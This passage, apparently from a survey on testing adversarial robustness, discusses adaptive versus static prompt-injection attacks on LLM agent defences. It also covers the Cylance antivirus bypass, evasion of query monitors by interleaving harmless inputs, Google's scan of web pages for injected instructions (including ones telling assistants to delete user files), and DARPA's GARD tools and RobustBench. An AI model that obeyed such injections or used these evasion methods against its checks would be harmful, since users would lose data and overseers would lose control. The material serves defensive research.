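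### What secrecy was worth

MELON works best if the attacker does not know that it runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one, such as summarising the same documents. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the instruction to make them probably came from the documents.

Against an agent based on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, the search attack succeeded on 76% of tasks without any information about MELON and on 95% with a full description of it. Keeping the design secret therefore protected about one task in five, which is useful but would not make the agent safe. That protection would end as soon as someone published the design, as MELON's developers had. The contest participants beat every challenge without knowing which defences they faced, or whether there were any.

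### The gap between static and adaptive tests

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared the success rates of static and adaptive attacks against seven defences and an undefended model. They took the most successful attack of each type in each case, then averaged the results. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

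These figures may overstate how much adaptation helps. The researchers ran static attacks on 420 cases but, to save computation, ran adaptive ones on only 40 cases that they had picked as vulnerable. A static success rate of 5% means 21 successful attacks out of 420. If all 21 were among the chosen 40, the static rate on those cases would already be above 50%. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap comes from choosing easier cases. The results for MetaSecAlign and GPT-5 Mini are better evidence that static tests mislead, because those gaps are far too large for a modest difference in tasks to explain.

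### What developers may claim

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) avoids overclaiming by limiting its threat model to static attacks, which are chosen without regard to the defended model. The method trains an agent to treat a document containing injections as it would the same document without them. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. The paper presents the method as an extra layer of protection alongside access controls and isolation.

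That claim is fair and useful, since some attackers will send the same text to everyone. But the 1.0% doesn't show that RAISED would resist an attacker who targets it. SecAlign++, the training method behind MetaSecAlign, scored 1.1% in the same comparison, and MetaSecAlign had a similarly low static score, yet the search attack succeeded against it on 96% of tasks. RAISED may do much better, but only an adaptive test could show that.

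*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes its filter as robust against strong adaptive attacks. The filter is an ordinary language model prompted to find injections and delete them before the agent reads the text. With GPT-4.1 as the filter, none of the static attacks succeeded. The researchers then used a program to develop new attacks against the protected agent. The best five had a combined success rate of 0.34%, compared with 36.99% for the same attacks on an agent without the filter.

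This is much better evidence than a static test, but it covers only one attack program. Shi and colleagues did not use white-box attacks, because the models in most agents are closed to outsiders, and they report no attacks by people. The program's attacks may also have been weak. When it trained against unprotected agents, its attacks succeeded against them 70.48% of the time, so adapting to the filter had made its attacks much weaker without getting them past the filter. PromptArmor resisted this program, but that does not show that it resists adaptive attackers in general.

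He and colleagues tested their own defence, RETA, more severely. Like PIPETTE, RETA trains an agent on varied injections and makes it check each action against the user's request. The researchers used six adaptive attack programs, each of which succeeded on fewer than 10% of the difficult cases. The average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. These tests, with 40 cases per attack, show that RETA resists current attack programs well. Six programs are much more convincing than one, but all six were automated, and people succeeded in every one of Nasr and colleagues' challenges. An independent contest with skilled human attackers would be the natural next test.

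### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance rises quickly even when a single attempt rarely succeeds:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
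| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding even once in 10,000 attempts below 5%, a defence can let through only about one attempt in 195,000. A test with a few hundred cases cannot establish a rate that low.

The contest shows the same effect with real attackers. Only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 350 independent attempts. Someone did solve the challenge, and all the others were solved too. A developer could accurately report the result as either a 0.2% success rate per submission or a 100% success rate for the challenge.

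Comparing success rates per submission can also mislead. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. The filter probably didn't make all five agents easier to fool. More skilled participants may have attempted the protected version, or participants may have learned from the unprotected one. A few persistent beginners can also lower the rate for any challenge.

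Real attempts are seldom independent. If an attack fails once, a hundred copies of it may fail too, so the formula can overstate the danger. It can also understate the danger, because attackers learn from failures and may improve with each attempt. When a defence involves randomness, even repeating the same attempt can work. One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined used random sampling and misclassified unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit a picture until the classifier got it wrong.

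### Whether unlimited attackers are realistic

A defence that fails against an attacker with full knowledge of it may still be useful against someone who knows less. Developers may reasonably argue that nobody will spend unlimited time and computing power attacking their product. A small company's booking assistant, for example, is unlikely to face experts who know everything about its defences. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) similarly argues that the field had concentrated too heavily on white-box attacks, and it tests nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of different strengths.

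Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not limit the attacker's computing power. If finding an adversarial example takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, they do not consider the second more robust. This is convincing when the difference is a few seconds, but less so when an attack needs far more computation. Having to spend $10,000 to prepare an attack would deter someone hoping to steal $100. Nasr and colleagues accept that the computation an attack requires can provide real security if there is enough of it, as it does in cryptography.

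The objection is weaker against the recent results than it appears, because the attackers did not need unlimited resources. Against the defended agents, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200, which is few enough for an ordinary criminal to send.

Limiting attempts can still help, and Evtimov and colleagues recommended cutting off anyone who sends several bad inputs. This works best if the attacker can practise only on the real target. Someone planning a prompt injection against a widely sold assistant can buy a copy, practise on it, and send the victim only the version that worked, so the victim's company would record just one attempt. A bank that builds its own fraud detector and keeps it private has a much better chance of noticing the practice runs.

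The best solution is to report how attack success changes with the number of attempts and the attacker's knowledge. A company could then find the success rate for attackers like its own and see how it would change if they became more determined.

### A checklist for testing a defence

A sound test combines the lessons of the three re-tests:

1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, including the number of attempts, and make a claim that others can test. "90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 with full white-box access" is such a claim, while "robust to adversarial attacks" is not.
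2. Finish the defence before the final attack. If the defence changes afterwards, attack it again.
3. Give the attackers the design, the code and, for a white-box claim, the model. Keep secret only what the operator could easily replace, such as a key.
4. Design attacks for this defence, beginning with the simplest one aimed at its weakest part. Automated packages such as AutoAttack are useful but not sufficient: on two of four defences, AutoAttack only partly succeeded where Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks succeeded completely.
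5. For image classifiers, look for the five signs of gradient masking, include attacks that do not use gradients, and continue until more steps and restarts make almost no difference.
6. For language models, use both search programs and skilled people, and tell the people how the defence works.
7. Check successes and failures by hand. One of Nasr and colleagues' attack programs learned to earn high scores without carrying out a meaningful attack, and models that judge attacks can themselves be fooled.
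8. Count a case as lost if any attack succeeds on it. If two attacks each fool a classifier on a different half of the pictures, its robust accuracy is 0%, not 50%.
9. Run static and adaptive attacks on the same cases, and compare the result with an undefended model and with the defence's individual parts.
10. Report the success rate per attempt and per task, the number of attempts, and the effect on ordinary use.
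11. Release the code and a working model so that outsiders can try to break the defence.

Few developers could do all this for every product, and a defence that passes may still fail later. Nasr and colleagues say that such a test can at most fail to show that the defence is broken. But a small team could follow most of the list with few resources, and it would probably learn more from spending a few days trying to break its own filter by hand than from running another static benchmark.

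### Which defences the failures count against

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were general ones, which their developers hoped would protect many different agents or chatbots, but generality does not seem to be why they failed. The filters had to decide whether a text was an attack from the text itself, which the attacker had written and could rewrite. Prompting, training and secret checks have the same weakness, according to He and colleagues, who argue that an agent should instead check whether its next action serves the user's request. A filter built for one company would also have this weakness if it worked the same way. Tailoring can help by letting the developer make a defence stricter, as Anthropic did for weapons, but a tailored defence still needs an adaptive test.

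The failures count against some defences inside a model more than others. Adversarial training survived the 2018 re-test because its developers had generated new strong attacks throughout training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still considers it robust in practice, though it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other threat models. Language-model developers have no attack program as dependable as PGD to train against, and the defences trained on fixed collections of attacks failed almost completely. RETA's results suggest that better training can narrow this gap, at least against automated attackers.

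The 2025 re-test by Nasr and colleagues excluded designs such as CaMeL, which fix the plan before the agent reads untrusted text, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen tasks. The researchers do not consider such designs a complete solution, since they suit only some tasks, and recommend testing them on tasks where untrusted text has to influence the plan. These designs are also general, so the re-tests are better evidence against relying on a model's judgement than against general defences. A developer can still use a filter to stop crude attacks, but should not rely on it alone to prevent an agent from emptying a bank account.

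## Which attacks deployed systems face

Adaptive tests show what skilled attackers can do to a defence, but not how often anyone attacks a working product this way or what methods they use. If attackers mostly have easier methods, general robustness is less useful. If they copy successful tricks and keep changing them, a defence tailored to known attacks will soon be out of date.

### Blurred logos

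Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for real attackers who had used gradients, as in the panda attack. They found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. One of their three industry case studies examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. As Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) note in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, the makers of a few pages had tried to evade the detector by blurring or cropping images and misspelling words, but none had used a published attack method.

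*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a phishing detector that compares a page's appearance with the websites of known brands. If a page closely resembles PayPal's site without belonging to PayPal, the detector blocks it. If the page resembles no known brand, the detector lets it through, and analysts check the cases in between. A blurred logo can therefore help a phishing page, because the page looks less like PayPal's to the detector but may still convince a customer in a hurry.

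In one study, researchers showed 126 people screenshots of real phishing pages that had got past a security company's detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. The best-made pages deceived most participants, including IT specialists, while most people easily recognised the crude ones. Most of the pages the company supplied were crude, but the researchers chose some of each kind, so their results don't show what share of evasive pages is dangerous. The results do suggest that the company could sensibly start by correcting the detector's errors on pages that also fool people.

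*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) interprets the commercial evidence differently. It cites more than 9,000 phishing pages that evaded the detector as a sign that criminals are turning to adversarial techniques, though ones based on knowledge of phishing rather than on image research. Apruzzese and colleagues called these samples "uncertain", and a detector can be uncertain about a page that nobody designed to evade it, so some of them may not have been attempts at evasion. Otherwise the disagreement is mostly about terminology. A page with a logo blurred on purpose is an adversarial example, but training a classifier against invisible changes to pixels is an indirect way to stop it.

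Similar doubts apply to network intrusion detection, which looks for signs of an attack in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers cannot see a deployed detector's gradients and that outsiders cannot easily query it. The detector's measurements also depend on one another, as in payment records. Simple changes made without knowledge of the detector are more practical than gradient attacks, and the paper considers most defences against gradient attacks not worthwhile in this field.

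*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view, but both papers cite work by Apruzzese and his co-authors for the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients, so they add little independent evidence for it. The claim would also be hard to disprove, because a successful evasion sets off no alarm and a disguised file contains no record of how its author chose the changes. There is good evidence that simple methods are common, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

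### The Cylance bypass

Researchers at Skylight Cyber got malware past Cylance's antivirus product by adding harmless strings, and published their method on 18 July 2019. One of them, Ashkenazy, told SearchSecurity in *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the bypass and their article about it took about a week.

The method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's official warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure as 50%. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who can try another program if the first fails.

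BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal. The bypass had defeated one component, and the product had other protections, such as controls on scripts and memory. The company responded by checking files for tampering, changing the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. According to the CERT Coordination Center, customers' software received the patch automatically from 21 July. The centre expected the patch to stop the published strings, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly allow similar attacks. It recommended additional checks elsewhere, such as on the email server.

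Attackers had to study this product to find the strings, but anyone could then have added them to most malware and used it against any customer. Customers could not have prevented this by adjusting the model to their own business. The vendor could fix the model for all of them within days, and separate checks on email or downloads might have stopped some of the files in the meantime. The case clearly shows a weakness in a commercial product, but neither the company nor the official warning reports that criminals used the bypass.

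### What an attacker needs first

Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers demand near-perfect defences but accept attacks that depend on unlikely conditions. Their main example is an attack published in 2023 on hospital software that looks for improper access to patient records. A doctor or nurse who wants to read a forbidden record also requests other records, chosen to make the forbidden request look normal. The attack assumes this person has full access to the detection model and knows much of the hospital's access log.

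An average week's log contained 82,498 accesses. An attacker with the whole log could hide the forbidden request 77% of the time and the covering requests every time. With partial knowledge of the log, these rates fell to 70% and 25%. Even 30% of the log is about 24,700 accesses, whereas Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 a week. That estimate is probably too low, since one visit may involve several accesses, but the gap is more than a hundredfold. Someone in the IT department might have the whole log, but could then bypass the detector.

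This is a convincing criticism of one attack. The researchers call the paper representative, but they don't measure how many other papers make similar assumptions.

They also examine four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only one involved criminals: the false-invoice fraud against a Chinese government office's face recognition system. In the other three, security researchers found or demonstrated a weakness:

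- Clearview AI, a face recognition company, had left source code and passwords on a badly configured server, which would have let an attacker download its models.
- Proofpoint, an email security company, included its model's scores in the headers of scanned emails. By sending many emails, researchers collected enough scores to train a substitute model, then used it to design emails that evaded the real one.
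- Kaspersky tested its own malware detector and showed that someone who could query it freely could build a substitute in the same way.

The Proofpoint case shows that laboratory methods can work on a commercial product. The company could still have made the attack harder without changing its classifier, by keeping the scores private or noticing the unusual number of emails. Similarly, Clearview AI needed to secure its server.

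Eykholt and colleagues therefore tested whether a monitor could notice an attacker's preparations. Attack programs usually send many nearly identical inputs in quick succession. The researchers attacked two CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and with the Square attack, a black-box method that uses the model's scores. Each combination had 100 trials. Without a monitor, every attack eventually succeeded, even on the adversarially trained network, probably because repeated rounds could add up to more than the usual perturbation budget. The researchers then added Blacklight, which raises an alarm if an input closely resembles one of the last 50:

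| Network and attack | Average queries to succeed without a monitor | Successful attacks with the monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary network, PGD | 7 | 41 of 100 |
| Adversarially trained network, PGD | 21 | 7 of 100 |
| Ordinary network, Square attack | 63 | 24 of 100 |
| Adversarially trained network, Square attack | 72 | 13 of 100 |

Adversarial training and monitoring worked better together than either did alone. Adversarial training delayed the attacks but didn't stop them, which gave the monitor more chances to detect them. This is a good reason not to treat robust models and system-level protections as alternatives.

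The Square results are more relevant to real products than the PGD results. PGD needs the model's gradients, which an attacker can usually calculate only with a copy of the model, and attackers of real products often don't have one.

Attackers can also hide their queries among harmless ones. When the PGD attacker sent 35 ordinary pictures between attack rounds, its successes against the robust network rose from 7 to 25, and with longer gaps almost every attack succeeded. Clearing the monitor's 50-input memory between the 15 or so rounds of a Square attack would take roughly 700 extra pictures. That might deter someone who pays for each query or faces a daily limit, but it would not stop a patient attacker, who could also spread the queries over several accounts.

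### Instructions hidden in web pages

Google made the broadest measurement of prompt injection by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of websites with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. A program first looked for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified the text by its purpose and by whether it was out of place on the page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often because they came from articles about prompt injection.

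Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted assistants to add useful context to a summary, and others wanted them to recommend a business over its competitors. One site's owner tried to keep AI agents away by sending them to a page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and several sites had instructions meant to make an assistant delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and found few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

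The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts or say whether it adjusted for differences in the size of the snapshots. The scan counted attempts and did not measure whether any agent obeyed them.

The attacks Google found may be unsophisticated partly because it searched for a list of familiar phrases, a method it acknowledges could miss unusual attacks. The archive also leaves out most social media, and it cannot include the private emails and shared documents that someone would use to attack a particular company. The study is therefore good evidence that crude injections are already on the public web, but weak evidence about targeted attacks.

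The security company Forcepoint has found the same injection templates on several websites. Its researchers think this suggests organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, although neither they nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google also saw a promotional injection that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written. Such tools could quickly spread a successful wording to many sites, and filters written for older wordings would then need updating.

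Someone who leaves a prompt injection on a public page for any agent that reads it may not know which defences those agents use. A general filter is more likely to stop this attacker than one who has studied a particular company's assistant. The harm grows with the agent's privileges, as Forcepoint points out, so a company cannot estimate its risk from the number of malicious pages alone.

Gavish (2026), a security engineer at Google, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection has no permanent fix, because models, their uses and the attacks all keep changing.

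### Who would notice an attack

If few companies look for attacks, published incidents are a poor guide to how common attacks are. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers from various industries about the barriers to defending their models. They recruited them through Upwork, a website for freelancers, without mentioning security, and spoke to each for about 80 minutes. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial attacks, and only one had ever implemented a defence. None reported monitoring a model for such attacks.

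Some participants misunderstood the danger. One worked for a company that let customers query its models over the internet, but thought an attacker would need to break into its internal systems to use adversarial examples. Others assumed the security department would deal with attacks, although several said they had little contact with that department.

A defence contractor, by contrast, said his team saw adversarial attacks "all the time". Many of the other participants worked on sales forecasts, property prices or logistics, where outsiders may have little opportunity or reason to submit misleading inputs. Leaving some of these models undefended may have been a reasonable choice, although Mink and colleagues treat the lack of defences as a problem to correct. But almost none of the participants had tested their models under attack, so they could not know whether they needed defences.

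Several participants hoped to find ready-made defences in the software libraries or cloud services they already used. Time was short, and some, especially in finance, would not accept any loss of accuracy. The defence contractor estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, and that all the resources would cost millions of dollars a year. This helps explain why general defences appeal to companies even where tailored ones would work better.

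Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from their sample, which was small and not meant to be representative. Even if they had chosen the 21 people at random, the true share who monitor for attacks could be as high as about 13%, although none of the 21 did. We can also learn little from the interviews about today's companies, many of which have since started using language-model agents.

Little monitoring can still leave the public record of attacks very incomplete. If attackers fooled models at 200 companies, 5% of those companies noticed and half of that 5% published what happened, the public would hear of five cases. Security vendors have the opposite bias, because they constantly look for attacks and have a commercial interest in the threats they find. A better estimate would come from companies that publish the results of random checks like those Raff and colleagues recommend,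 even when they find no attacks.

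## Open tools, benchmarks and competitions, and whether they speed progress

Several of the data scientists Mink and colleagues interviewed hoped to find ready-made defences in software they already used. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried to provide them through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme, which ran from 2019 to 2024. GARD began as a search for general defences but became best known for the free tools it released for testing defences.

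### What GARD set out to build

According to DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), existing defences protected against attacks chosen in advance and failed against others. DARPA's GARD programme was meant to develop "broad-based defenses" against the many attacks possible in a given scenario. Hava Siegelmann, then the programme's manager, compared such a defence to the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. The comparison is a better fit for a defence that someone keeps updating than for one finished before an attack.

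DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, excluded work aimed only at specific attacks. DARPA praised adversarial training for resisting any attack algorithm within the perturbation budget, but objected that the training was slow and that attackers could still succeed with changes measured in a different norm.

DARPA planned to test the new defences in scenarios, each with its own threat model. A scenario might involve an attacker who knew nothing about the model, or one who put stickers on a street sign. Some would give more weight to the computing resources a defence used, or to one type of error. DARPA wanted partly to learn which defence worked best in a particular situation, so it expected the choice of defence to depend on the deployment, even in a programme devoted to general defences.

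To score a defence, DARPA compared four accuracies: the ordinary model without an attack (*N*), the ordinary model under attack (*P*), a model with an existing defence under the same attack (*B*), and a model with the new defence under that attack (*M*). It combined them in two ratios:

share of lost accuracy recovered = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

improvement over the existing defence = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

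Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 10%, an existing defence raises it to 40%, and a new one raises it to 70%. The new defence recovers 60 of the 80 lost points, a ratio of 0.75, and twice as many as the existing one.

By the final phase, DARPA wanted the first ratio to exceed 0.95 and the second to exceed 3 for images. In this example, the first target requires more than 86% accuracy under attack. The second cannot be met, because even a perfect defence would recover only 2.67 times as much accuracy as the existing one. For sound and video, the second target was 100, which a defence could meet only if existing methods recovered less than 1% of the lost accuracy. A high second ratio can therefore mean that the older defence was very weak.

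The first target was ambitious even for small images. If attacks cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from about 95% to zero, Bartoldson and colleagues' network, with 73.71% robust accuracy, recovers about 78% of the lost accuracy. DARPA's web page for the programme, *GARD*, lists the tools the programme released but gives no scores against the targets.

DARPA did not let the same organisation develop defences and build the testing platform. This rule was sensible because developers had often tested their own defences with attacks that were too weak. But the programme relied only on published attacks, and the teams had ample notice of the scenarios. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with well-known methods, so published attacks can be enough if testers adapt them to each defence. DARPA's call asked testers to adapt attacks to the scenarios, but did not explicitly require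 a new attack for every defence.

### The tools that GARD released

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced a collection of free tools and teaching material. One of the tools, Armory, built mainly by the contractor Two Six Technologies, is a platform for running the same tests on different defences. It measures a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, then under attack, then under attack with a defence added. One of its defences compresses a picture as a JPEG file to remove fine noise.

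Armory's attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that IBM started before GARD. ART also contains defences, and covers poisoning and model theft as well as adversarial examples. APRICOT is a dataset for testing object detectors against physical patches. Researchers can use it to repeat an experiment without printing and photographing the patches themselves.

Google contributed a set of defences that it knew were broken, on which researchers could practise finding faults before they tested their own work. This practice was probably as useful as another defence would have been, because DARPA had seen developers claim that a defence worked against a wide range of attacks and then find that a slight variation defeated it.

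*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the team hoped one set of techniques would apply broadly across AI models. A related programme would focus more specifically on military needs.

### Draper's case for a shared toolkit

Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher, took over GARD shortly before work started. In a 2023 interview for Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, he said that computer security had never had a "silver bullet", meaning one defence that would last, and that he did not really expect AI to have one either.

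Draper's alternative was to shorten the time between a new attack and a widely used defence. If developers all built their systems around ART, many people would start looking for a defence when a new attack appeared. Once someone found one, every company using the same interfaces could download it. This was why he preferred one widely used toolkit to twenty competing ones.

He also wanted the tools in use before large-scale attacks began. People had connected the world's computers before thinking much about malicious users, and defenders had been trying to catch up ever since. Releasing the software free would help it spread quickly. Civilian companies needed it too, because an enemy could paralyse a city by making its self-driving cars crash, without attacking any military system. And because countries buy software from one another, American products would be unsafe if the foreign code in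 them had vulnerabilities.

Lastly, Draper argued that robust models usually lose some accuracy, so regulators cannot decide how much robustness to require without measurements of both. Insurers of self-driving cars have the same problem. Armory was meant to let people who test and buy AI systems measure the risk, even if they had not built the systems.

One of his examples, that malware makers had used an AI attack against a security company's customers as early as 2017, is doubtful. The transcript garbles the company's name, but he seems to mean Cylance. The documented bypass of Cylance's product came from researchers in 2019, not from criminals. His case for acting early does not depend on this example, but the evidence that attacks had already moved from laboratories to real products was weaker than he suggested.

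In 2021, Draper compared AI security with cryptography, saying that cryptographers had "embraced transparency" and found that a technology improves if people are free to attack it. In 2023, he pointed out that engineers can calculate how much protection a longer encryption key provides, but nobody can make a similar calculation for most AI defences. GARD funded research on a theory that would make such calculations possible, though Draper thought much work remained.

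That gap weakens the comparison with cryptography. Adding one bit to the key of a well-designed cipher doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the user. With language models, Howe and colleagues found that doubling the computation of both attacker and defender helped the attacker. Public testing can leave cryptographers with a cipher that lasts for decades, but it has mostly shown that machine-learning defences fail.

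Draper's argument for speed still holds for at least some defences despite this objection. A company can install a new filter quickly, much as antivirus customers receive an update. Updating a defence that relies on adversarial training is slower, because a new robust model needs another expensive round of training.

### After the funding ended

Draper hoped that IBM and Two Six would lead an international community that no longer needed DARPA. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

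ART still has many users, but Armory seems to have very few. The ART figures below come from pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* for downloads, Open Hub's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* for annual activity and OpenTrain AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* for the latest change. Those for Armory's successor, Armory-library, come from Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, part of a site that tracks open-source software:

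| | ART | Armory-library |
|---|---:|---:|
| Downloads in one month | 27,716 | 61 |
| Contributors in one year | 14 | 3 |
| Code changes in one year | 592 | 73 |
| Latest change recorded | December 2025 | July 2025 |

ART's download count dates from about June 2026, while the other annual and monthly figures run to the summer or early autumn of 2025. Automated systems also download the same package repeatedly, so 27,716 downloads does not mean 27,716 users. Still, the difference between the two tools is very large. Most of the 35 people who ever contributed to Armory had stopped by its last recorded year.

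ART has outlived its DARPA funding, but it depends on very few people and is less active than it looks. In Ecosyste.ms' *adversarial-robustness-toolbox issue stats*, programs made 101 of the 135 changes proposed in a year, and nearly all automated proposals over the project's life came from a program that updates the other software ART depends on. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, from the Linux Foundation, which now hosts the project, counts contributors from 126 organisations but only three active maintainers who can approve changes. The median wait for a response is 30 days.

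New defences do not reach all users at once. Armory-library requires ART 1.15.1, several releases behind version 1.20.1, which came out in July 2025. More than a third of ART's downloads in a recent quarter were of older versions. Companies often have good reasons to keep a version that works, but Draper's plan relied on them adopting improvements quickly.

The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) received some of the tools. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said in March 2024 that the department could adapt them to its needs. He described the programme's defences as state of the art, but DefenseScoop's account of his talk includes no test results. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists ART and Armory among the office's testing tools.

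Armory became less open for a time. Two Six Technologies began the military version in 2023 on a closed server because CDAO had not decided how to handle open-source software, according to the company's *Armory open-source strategy*. The company then proposed to publish that version as the new Armory while keeping the military's planning notes private. Outsiders can suggest changes, but only Two Six staff can accept them.

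IBM's toolbox, ART, also has a military extension called HEART, which offers a selection of ART's methods for the department's uses. The methods are organised by the kind of change an attack makes, what the attacker knows and whether the attack could be carried out on a physical object. A general library has thus become the starting point for context-specific testing. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* describes the wider programme as a way to test AI models, but does not name any military system that uses a defence from GARD.

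### AutoAttack and RobustBench

GARD let testers choose among many attacks and scenarios. AutoAttack takes the opposite approach and runs the same attacks with the same settings on every image classifier. This prevents developers from choosing a weak attack, deliberately or by accident. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes its four parts:

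- A version of PGD that needs no tuning and tries to raise the ordinary training loss.
- The same method with a loss based on the gaps between class scores, which can still give a useful gradient when a very confident network makes the ordinary loss almost flat.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- The Square attack, which uses the model's scores but no gradients.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four attacks on it. Some defences make one attack fail while another still works, and two attacks with the same success rate may fool a network on different pictures.

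An example in the documentation for RobustBench, the leaderboard built around AutoAttack, shows how a slightly stronger set of attacks can lower a reported accuracy. In the example, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, an adversarially trained network classified 46 of 50 unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. A simple PGD attack left 29 correct, or 58%. AutoAttack's first component left 27 correct, and adding the second left 26, or 52%. Fifty pictures are far too few for a reliable score.

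When researchers re-tested many published models with AutoAttack, almost all had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced the leaderboard in *RobustBench* (2020). They wanted to track real progress in a field with more than 3,000 papers, many of which had overestimated robustness. A classifier can enter only if it follows three rules:

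1. Its gradients are generally not zero.
2. It uses no randomness when it classifies a picture, so the same picture always gives the same scores.
3. It does not run a search or optimisation loop for each picture.

Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming more robust. Excluding them makes AutoAttack's results more trustworthy, but it also leaves out some promising methods. Randomized smoothing is excluded because it uses random noise, even though it provides certified robustness. A monitor that detects repeated queries is excluded because it is not part of the classifier, although Eykholt and colleagues found that it stopped many attacks.

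A fixed attack can miss adversarial examples, so the leaderboard lists each model's best known robust accuracy alongside its AutoAttack result (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). Anyone can submit a stronger adaptive attack. AutoAttack also warns users when it detects signs that its result may be too high.

MeanSparse's record may already need correcting. Amini and colleagues reported 75.28% robust accuracy for it, but RobustBench lists what appears to be the same network at 73.10%. That is below the 73.71% listed for Bartoldson and colleagues' network, to which Amini and colleagues had added MeanSparse. A second network with MeanSparse scores 68.94%, while one of the same basic design without it scores 71.07%. The list gives no reason for the lower scores. A stronger attack aimed at MeanSparse would explain them, and would also mean that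 MeanSparse had worked mostly by hiding gradients. The highest well-supported figure on the list is therefore 73.71%.

This is how an open benchmark should work. Amini and colleagues could improve a published network without training their own, others could test the result, and readers can now see the lower score. However, people who look only at the AutoAttack column will still see the higher score of 75.28%.

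### AgentDojo and public contests

AgentDojo provides shared tasks for testing language-model agents, but no attack program as dependable as AutoAttack is for images. Researchers count both the user's tasks an agent completes and the prompt injections that succeed, so they can tell when a defence looks safe mainly because the agent no longer does much.

Scores on a shared set of tasks are not always comparable. CaMeL's completion rate, for example, ranged from about 30% to 67% among teams that used different language models and adapted the software in different ways. RobustBench largely avoids this problem by publishing the exact network it tests. An agent benchmark could do the same if developers submitted the whole agent, including its model, prompts, tools and permissions.

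AgentDojo's older attacks are also losing their value as a test. GPT-5 Mini resisted all the static ones without any defence, so they cannot show whether a defence helps that model. The tasks remain useful, but researchers need to keep replacing the attacks.

Public contests produce new attacks because participants invent them while competing. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, participants beat every challenge without knowing which defences they faced, which suggests that the defences share a weakness.

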